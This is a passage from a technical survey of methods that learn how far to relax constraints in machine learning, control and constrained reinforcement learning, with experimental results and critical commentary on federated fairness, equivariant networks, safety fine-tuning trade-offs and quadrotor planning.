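| Largest relaxation only | 92.7 | 3.8 | 28.1 |

The three powers gave similar results. Penalizing only the largest relaxation helped the worst-performing client much more, and that client's accuracy must have been at least 64.6%. The paper's text says this client's accuracy fell, but its figures imply that it rose. Hounie and colleagues connect this penalty to Rawlsian fairness, which judges an outcome by how the worst-off fare.

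The difference arises because once one client's limit has been loosened by some amount, loosening every other client's limit by the same amount adds nothing to the cost. The method therefore in effect chooses one looser limit for all clients, and the hardest cases no longer get a larger allowance than the rest. But the results in the last row are almost identical to those of the constrained method without relaxation, which had a mean of 92.6%, a middle spread of 3.5 and a range of 28.6. This cost protected the worst client but lost nearly everything that relaxation had gained for the others.

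In the invariance task, the same cost was 1.2 to 2.4 points less accurate than the quadratic cost on three Fashion-MNIST datasets, presumably because it could not single out the false requirements. The linear cost was the most accurate on all three, but only by 0.1 to 0.7 points over the quadratic cost. This is slightly awkward for the method, since a linear cost is the closest to the fixed penalties it was meant to improve on. Hounie and colleagues note that their algorithm takes a different path through training than a fixed penalty does and can reach a different solution.

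In the federated task, the step sizes for the relaxations and multipliers had little effect on accuracy. Across 12 combinations, mean accuracy stayed between 80.9% and 81.8%.

### Symmetries that hold only partly

Later papers applied the idea to larger models and harder data. An early one, written without Chamon, was *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Hounie, Porras-Valenzuela and Ribeiro, 2024), which limited the error at each future step instead of only the average. In one exchange-rate forecast over 720 steps, a model with fixed limits exceeded them from step 341 onwards, even in training. Relaxing the hardest limits made the rest easier to meet and lowered a peak in the test error around step 150.

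Manolache, Chamon and Niepert (2025) also address the problem of uncertain invariances in *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization*. A network is *equivariant* if transforming its input transforms its output in the matching way. For instance, rotating a set of moving particles should rotate their predicted paths too. Engineers can build this property into a network's layers, but real data often follow the symmetry only approximately, so their method determines during training how strictly to impose it.

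They gave each layer i two parts, one equivariant and one unrestricted, and multiplied the unrestricted part by a number γᵢ. The nominal requirement is γᵢ = 0 in every layer, which makes the whole network equivariant. Training starts from γᵢ = 1, and the multipliers gradually push the γᵢ towards 0. The resilient version requires only |γᵢ| ≤ uᵢ and penalizes the relaxations uᵢ quadratically.

A relaxation here has a concrete meaning. Manolache and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on the layers, the network's departure from exact symmetry is at most

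2γ̄(M + Cγ̄)^(L−1) · LB²‖x‖,

where γ̄ is the largest |γᵢ|, L is the number of layers, ‖x‖ is the size of the input, and M, B and C are constants that limit how strongly the layers and the transformations can amplify their inputs. When γ̄ is small, halving it roughly halves the bound.

The researchers tested this on motion-capture recordings of people, from which the network predicts how the body will move. Strict rotational symmetry is doubtful for such data, probably because gravity makes up different from down. With the fixed requirement γᵢ = 0, the γᵢ kept oscillating around zero throughout training, whereas on a dataset of three-dimensional shapes they had settled at zero within the first third of training. The table gives the mean squared test error, multiplied by 100.

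| Network | Running | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly equivariant | 35.3 ± 3.2 | 8.5 ± 1.0 |
| Both parts, requirement γᵢ = 0 | 32.6 ± 1.6 | 7.5 ± 0.3 |
| Both parts, resilient requirement | 23.8 ± 1.5 | 7.4 ± 0.2 |

For running, the resilient network reduced the error by about a third. For walking, the improvement was smaller, and almost all of it came without relaxation. The early layers received larger relaxations than the late ones, and all the relaxations shrank during training. Nobody would have known to set the levels in this pattern by hand, so the experiment gives a good reason to learn them.

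The experiment on motion data did not test the same two-part network with no symmetry requirement. It therefore shows a clear gain from relaxing the requirement, but not whether keeping the rest of it helped. The extra parts also lengthened each pass through the data from 0.70 to 1.11 seconds.

### A requirement for every training example

A model can meet a requirement on average and still fail badly on particular inputs. In *Every Sample Counts* (July 2026), Hounie and colleagues, again without Chamon, imposed a requirement on each training example when fine-tuning small language models. Each example has its own multiplier and relaxation. The relaxations carry a quadratic penalty whose coefficient, β, has the same role as α in the 2023 method.

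One task was to choose between calling a software tool, asking the user for missing information, answering directly, and reporting that no suitable tool was available. Relaxing the requirements raised accuracy slightly, from 79.5% to 80.0% for one model and from 83.7% to 84.1% for another.

Another task was ranking search results so that the relevant passage comes first and the other top passages are short. Relevance was measured by the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the right passage. Unrelaxed requirements gave a relevance of 0.743, with top passages averaging 67 tokens (words or pieces of words). With β = 1, relevance fell to 0.678 and the length to 56 tokens. An average requirement that produced passages of the same length had a relevance of only 0.638, so relaxing individual requirements lost less relevance for the same reduction in length.

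In the third task, on safety, the fine-tuned model had to stay close to a helpful but unsafe version of Llama-7B, an older open model, while giving a high probability to refusing each unsafe prompt and a low probability to refusing each safe one. The researchers measured helpfulness by how often a stronger model preferred the new answers to the original model's, after correcting for length. A score of 50% means no loss of helpfulness. To measure safety, they counted refusals on one set of unsafe prompts and used a classifier to judge whether answers to another set were harmless.

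| Requirement | Helpfulness | Unsafe prompts refused | Answers judged harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.9% |
| On average, strictest level | 41.2% | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| On average, middle level | 44.2% | 70.0% | 88.0% |
| Each example, not relaxed | 45.0% | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Each example, β = 20 | 46.8% | 73.0% | 76.6% |
| Each example, β = 10 | 48.4% | 49.3% | 61.2% |
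| Each example, β = 5 | 49.9% | 21.0% | 45.8% |

Individual requirements without relaxation were the best choice for a user who cares about safety. They matched the strictest average requirement on both safety measures and preserved more helpfulness. Relaxing them gave up too much safety for the helpfulness it added. At β = 20, the model gained 1.8 points of helpfulness but stopped refusing about a quarter of the unsafe prompts. Hounie and colleagues say that this version still beats average requirements when refusal rates are high. That is true of the refusals in the table, but the middle average requirement led to more answers judged harmless (88.0% against 76.6%).

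The relaxation worked as designed in all three tasks, but the tasks differed in whether the user would want to compromise on the requirement. A user may accept a slightly less relevant search result to get a shorter one, but few developers would accept harmful answers for a small gain in helpfulness.

A requirement met on every training example may also fail on new ones. On a different safety dataset, individual requirements changed the model's behaviour on the training prompts but made almost no difference on the test prompts. In a separate experiment on human preferences between answers, a model trained with individual requirements favoured the preferred answer in 5% more of the training examples than one trained with a standard method, but in no more of the test examples.

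## Control and reinforcement learning: relaxing requirements on behaviour over time

A controller chooses a sequence of actions, such as the thrust of a drone's motors, subject to requirements on how the system behaves along the way. Requirements that were feasible when an engineer wrote them can become infeasible during operation if the wind rises or a motor fails, and nobody may be there to rewrite them. Chamon and co-authors worked on this problem in 2020, before the idea of relaxing requirements was applied to supervised learning.

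### Asking what a different requirement would have given

Chamon, Paternain and Ribeiro (2020), in *Counterfactual Programming for Optimal Control*, argue that an autonomous system has to learn which tasks it can perform as well as how to perform them. They look for a relaxation u such that

P*(v) − P*(u) ≥ h(u) − h(v)

for every other relaxation v that makes the requirements feasible. In words, switching from v to u improves the objective by at least as much as it adds to the relaxation cost. The comparison covers every feasible v because the nominal requirements may be infeasible, in which case they offer no performance to compare with.

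Checking this inequality directly would mean solving the control problem again for each v. Lagrange multipliers make that unnecessary because they measure how much the objective would improve if a requirement were slightly looser. Chamon and colleagues proved, for convex problems, that u satisfies the inequality exactly when the marginal relaxation cost equals the multiplier. The 2023 paper uses the same condition for its resilient equilibrium. A primal-dual algorithm can enforce this condition while solving the control problem once.

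They tested the algorithm on a simulated vehicle that has to stop at a given point. Friction rises as the vehicle approaches, then vanishes within a distance of 0.3. The vehicle can measure friction only where it is. Every half second, it plans three steps ahead as if friction will stay the same, then carries out only the first step.

The standard controller for such a task minimises a weighted sum of the squared positions, velocities and inputs. With equal weights, the vehicle took 53 steps to reach the goal, because the controller's objective penalised the extra energy needed to cross the high-friction region quickly. The researchers instead required the positions, velocities and inputs to be zero at every step, which is impossible unless the vehicle starts at the goal, and let the algorithm relax these requirements with a quadratic cost. The vehicle then arrived in 19 steps and used 1.5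 units of input energy. With the weight on position and velocity 3.3 times as high, the standard controller also took 19 steps, but it used 1.81 units.

This task has no objective apart from the requirements, so the algorithm only divides an unavoidable relaxation among them. Each requirement limits a squared quantity, and the relaxation cost squares it again, so the controller in effect minimises a sum of fourth powers. A position error five times as large as the input counts 25 times as much in a sum of squares but 625 times as much in a sum of fourth powers, which helps explain why the vehicle pushed harder. An engineer could have written down the fourth powers directly, so the test supports letting the trade-off vary with the situation more strongly than it supports the need to compute it from multipliers.

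### Robustness and resilience

Control engineers usually deal with disturbances by choosing a *robust* plan, one that meets the requirements in the worst case or with a probability of at least 1 − δ. In *Resilient Control* (2020), Chamon, Amice and colleagues point out that planning for every contingency can make the problem infeasible, or make the plan perform very poorly even when conditions are good. They also note that a plan that works with a probability of 1 − δ can fail arbitrarily badly the rest of the time. They define *resilience* as the ability to change the task when a disturbance makes the original one too hard.

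Let z be the plan, J(z) its cost and ξ a disturbance. The resilient problem gives each requirement a separate relaxation for each disturbance:

minimise over z and u ≥ 0: J(z) + E[h(u(ξ))]

subject to: gᵢ(z, ξ) ≤ uᵢ(ξ), for every requirement i and disturbance ξ

The average E weights each disturbance by its likelihood f(ξ). At the equilibrium, the marginal gain from loosening a requirement under ξ equals the marginal relaxation cost multiplied by f(ξ). With the cost αu², this gives

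u(ξ) = λ(ξ) / (2αf(ξ)).

For the same multiplier, a disturbance that is half as likely gets twice the relaxation.

Suppose a drone must set aside a battery reserve θ at a cost of θ². It needs 1 unit in ordinary weather and 3 in a storm, and the relaxation cost is 10u².

| Probability of a storm | Reserve θ | Shortfall in ordinary weather | Shortfall in a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 2.07 |
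| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

A robust plan with δ = 0.05 would set aside 1 unit when the probability of a storm is 0.01, and 3 units in the other two rows. Its reserve jumps from no preparation for storms to full preparation, while the resilient reserve grows gradually. But in the first row the resilient plan falls slightly short even in ordinary weather, although it could have set aside 1 unit.

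Chamon and colleagues also proved that the resilient plan is a robust plan for some δ if the relaxation cost is the same for every violation, whatever its size. Unlike the robust approach, the resilient approach can also take the size of a violation into account.

Their first test shows this difference. A shepherd wants to stay near home while watching sheep scattered at random over a circular field, but can see far enough to cover only 90% of the field. Under the robust plan, with δ = 0.2, the shepherd moves only as far from home as needed to meet the required probability. Under the resilient plan, the shepherd goes to the centre, which is farther from home but ensures that no sheep is far out of range. Chamon and colleagues conclude that neither plan is better, since they optimise different things.

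### Exceeding a limit because it pays

In the second test, a simulated half-kilogram quadrotor had to fly down a hallway and reach a target area within 15 time steps. At step 13 it might hit a box of unknown weight. The probability was 0.5 that there was no box, 0.4 that there was a 0.1 kg box, and 0.05 each for a 1 kg box and a 10 kg box. No plan met all the requirements for every weight, so the robust controller, with δ = 0.1, planned only for no box or the lightest one. The resilient controller could relax the thrust limit and the target area.

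The robust plan got the quadrotor to the target area with the light box but not with the heavier ones. The resilient plan exceeded the thrust limit by enough to push the 1 kg box almost into the target area. For the 10 kg box, it relaxed the target area requirement instead, so the quadrotor stopped short.

The resilient plan also exceeded the thrust limit early in the flight to get close to the wall sooner and shorten the route, although no box made this necessary. Chamon and colleagues call such violations "unnecessary yet beneficial". They occur because the cost of relaxation is quadratic, so a small first relaxation adds almost nothing to it.

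Control engineers can avoid this with a steep linear penalty on constraint violations. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that such a penalty is "exact" in convex problems, meaning that the controller violates a constraint only when it cannot satisfy them all.

Whether the early burst of thrust is sensible depends on why the limit exists. If the limit protects the motors from gradual wear, exceeding it briefly may be worthwhile. If it is the most thrust the motors can produce, they cannot carry out the resilient plan, and Chamon and colleagues acknowledge that only the robust plan is practical in that case.

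In a third test, the controller adapted its plan during the flight. It planned ten steps ahead, carried out one, measured the wind and planned again, assuming the wind would stay the same. This time it could relax the thrust limit and the boundaries of the safe region. When a gust pushed the quadrotor towards a wall, the controller exceeded the thrust limit to keep it inside the region on that side, although this meant leaving the region on the other side afterwards. According to the paper, the quadrotor would otherwise have hit the wall.

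### Requirements that must not bend

Chamon and colleagues separate *critical requirements*, which must never be relaxed, from requirements that can be relaxed as long as violations are small and brief. If the critical requirements are so strict that no plan can satisfy every requirement, relaxing the others may allow a plan that still satisfies the critical ones.

The paper combines both kinds of requirement in one optimisation problem, with a penalty that grows gradually for violating a flexible requirement and a fixed penalty for violating a critical one. It does not solve this problem. The fixed penalty makes the problem non-convex, and because it jumps at the limit and is flat everywhere else, an algorithm cannot use its slope to choose a direction.

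A fixed penalty also fits the definition of a critical requirement poorly, because a critical requirement must hold under all circumstances. If a violation adds 100 to the objective being minimized and avoiding it would add 150, the optimal plan is to violate the requirement. So a plan that solves the combined problem would meet critical requirements only with some probability, which depends on the penalty.

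The box experiment already used a simpler option, keeping the critical requirements as ordinary constraints. Its resilient controller could not relax the limits on tilt or the minimum distance from the walls for any possible box, and the problem stayed convex. But the critical requirements must then be feasible together in every case the planner considers. When they are not, the engineer has to decide which cases to leave out, which is the original difficulty of robust control.

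### Learning a policy under requirements

The control papers assume that the planner has a model of the system in which the problem is convex. Reinforcement learning addresses a broader class of problems, in which an agent learns a *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) that earns as much reward as possible over time. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024) extended learned relaxations to this setting in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Chamon is not a co-author, though Ribeiro co-wrote the earlier work.

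They use a *constrained Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a, and the next state depends at random on s and a alone. The agent receives a reward and m further scores, called utilities, one for each requirement. The value V₀(π) is the expected total reward under policy π, where a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now, for a discount factor γ below 1. V₁(π), …, Vₘ(π) are the same totals for the utilities. The relaxed problem is

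maximise over π: V₀(π)

subject to: Vᵢ(π) ≥ bᵢ − uᵢ, for i = 1, …, m

Here bᵢ is the nominal level. Each requirement sets a minimum, so a positive uᵢ loosens it. The minimum applies to the expected total, not to each run. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an alternative that constrains individual sequences of states and actions.

Unlike Hounie and colleagues, Ding and colleagues also allow a negative uᵢ, which tightens the requirement. This makes sense if the original requirement was too lax. Tightening never improves the objective, so it can only happen if it lowers the user's cost. In the one-parameter example, the objective is (θ−3)² and the requirement is θ ≤ 1. If the cost is 10(eᵘ − 1), the marginal cost at u = 0 is 10 and the multiplier is only 4, so a small tightening lowers the cost by more than it worsens the objective, and the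 equilibrium is at about u = −0.64. But the experiments in the paper all use quadratic costs, which penalise tightening as well as relaxing, so none of them shows a requirement becoming stricter.

Ding and colleagues proved that the optimal value is concave in the relaxation, although it is not a convex or concave function of the policy's action probabilities. This is because rewards and utilities are simple sums over how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted, and any mixture of two policies' frequencies belongs to some third policy. If one policy has a reward of 10 and a utility of 2, and another has 4 and 8, then some policy has exactly 7 and 5. The gaps that prevented an equilibrium in the example with models A, B and C therefore cannot occur, and no idealised class of functions is needed to fill them.

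### Two algorithms

The first algorithm resembles the one for supervised learning. In each round it shifts the policy towards actions with a higher value, where the value includes the utilities weighted by their multipliers. It then adjusts the relaxations and the multipliers. Ding and colleagues proved that after T rounds the average gap to the optimal value and the average violation of the relaxed requirements are at most of order 1/√T. Halving these bounds therefore takes four times as many rounds, regardless of the number of states and actions.

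This guarantee covers only averages. If the policy falls short of a requirement by 1 in every odd round and exceeds it by 1 in every even round, the average violation is zero. The last policy can therefore still fail the requirement, as the last model could in the reoffending experiment. Such oscillation is common when one update raises a quantity that another lowers.

The second algorithm reduces the oscillation by predicting where the next update will lead, computing the direction of change there, and applying that direction from the starting point. The simplest case is a pair of numbers x and y, where the update of x lowers the product xy and the update of y raises it. With a step size of 0.5, ordinary simultaneous updates move the pair 12% further from the solution (0, 0) in every round. Using the directions computed at the predicted point moves it about 10% closer.

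For this algorithm, Ding and colleagues proved that the last policy itself converges. It comes within ε of both the best value and the relaxed requirements after on the order of 1/ε² rounds. The proof needs stronger assumptions: the relaxation cost must be strongly convex, every state must have some chance of being the starting state, and any two optimal policies must visit each state equally often. The bound also contains a constant that depends on the problem and could be large.

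### Tests on small problems

The first test used a random problem with 20 states and 5 actions, small enough for the researchers to compute the exact solution for comparison. The requirement was a utility of at least 8, but no policy could reach more than about 5.56. With the cost αu², the second algorithm converged to the exact solution for α = 0.03, 0.2 and 1. The first algorithm converged to it for the two larger values but oscillated at 0.03.

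In the second test, an agent moved between three locations, S0, S1 and S2. It had to maximise its time at S0 while spending enough time at S1 and S2. It could remain at S1 or S2 but had to leave S0 after each visit. S1 gives a utility of 1 per unit of discounted time and S2 gives 1.2, and the agent was required to earn 7 from S1 and 9 from S2. This would take 7 + 7.5 = 14.5 units, but with a discount factor of 0.9 the total is only 10, so the requirements were infeasible even with no time at S0.

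With the cost 0.1(u₁² + u₂²), the equilibrium is where the reward gained by moving time to S0 equals the marginal increase in cost. Moving a unit of time from S1 to S0 gains 1 in reward and raises the cost by 0.2u₁, so u₁ = 5. Moving a unit from S2 to S0 also gains 1 in reward, but it loses 1.2 in utility and so raises the cost by 0.24u₂, which makes u₂ about 4.17. The agent then spends about 4 units of time at S0, 2 at S1 and 4 at S2. As in the supervised examples, this loosens the requirements by more than is needed to make them feasible.

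Both algorithms relaxed one requirement more than the other, but they needed a small step size and ran for 100,000 rounds on this three-state problem. The first algorithm again tended to oscillate.

The third test placed the three areas on a 10 × 10 grid and kept the same infeasible requirements. Without relaxation, the second algorithm produced a policy that never monitored S0, the area where it was meant to maximise time. Presumably, because no policy could meet the requirements, their multipliers grew until they outweighed the reward. With relaxation, the policy divided its time among all three areas and earned more reward.

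The failure is striking, but the comparison favours relaxation because an algorithm without it has no correct answer to find when the requirements are infeasible. A fixed penalty tuned by hand might also have produced a balanced policy, but the paper does not test one.

### What still stands in the way of larger problems

The theory covers only finite sets of states and actions, and the largest test had 100 states. The algorithms also need the exact value of each policy, which in practice requires knowing how the environment responds to every action. Ding and colleagues list sample-based algorithms and function approximation, such as neural networks, as future work. No published algorithm seems to remove both limits with comparable guarantees, although other papers address parts of the problem.

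*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu and Li, 2026) proves how many episodes of experience are enough when the requirements have fixed levels. If the user tolerates violations of up to ε, the number grows in proportion to 1/ε². Allowing no violation multiplies the bound by H²/ζ², where H is the length of an episode and ζ measures how much room the requirements leave. For H = 10 and ζ = 0.5, the factor is 400. The bound grows without limit as ζ approaches zero, so learning from samples is hardest to guarantee in the cases where relaxing the requirements would help most.

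*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) comes closer to treating the requirement levels as unknown, since its learner has to estimate them from noisy observations. But the environment still sets the levels, and the learner does not weigh them against the reward. *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also treats the requirement as a fact about the environment, which the agent discovers while it learns to act. Discovering the requirement is better than relaxing it when a true limit exists, such as the distance at which a robot would hit a wall, but it doesn't help when the level is a matter of choice.

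Before the 2024 paper, *Learning Resilient Radio Resource Management Policies with Graph Neural Networks* (2022) used neural-network policies with learned relaxations to share wireless capacity among users who were each supposed to get a minimum data rate. In networks with 4 access points and 40 users, the relaxations were generally largest for users with weak signals or strong interference. This is intended, but it has the same drawback as in the experiment with 100 clients, because the people with the worst connections get the weakest guarantee.

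A more recent method relaxes the requirement on individual actions instead of the whole specification. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), a filter changes each proposed action as little as possible to meet a safety condition, but it can leave a shortfall, subject to a quadratic penalty. The permitted shortfall grows with σ, the disagreement among the networks that estimate safety. If the proposed action misses the condition by 1 and the other constants are 1, the filter leaves a shortfall of σ²/(1 + σ²), which is 0.2 for σ = 0.5 and 0.8 for σ = 2. The filter therefore enforces safety least when the safety estimates are most uncertain. This limits the effect of unreliable estimates on the action, but for a critical requirement most engineers would want stricter enforcement as uncertainty grows.
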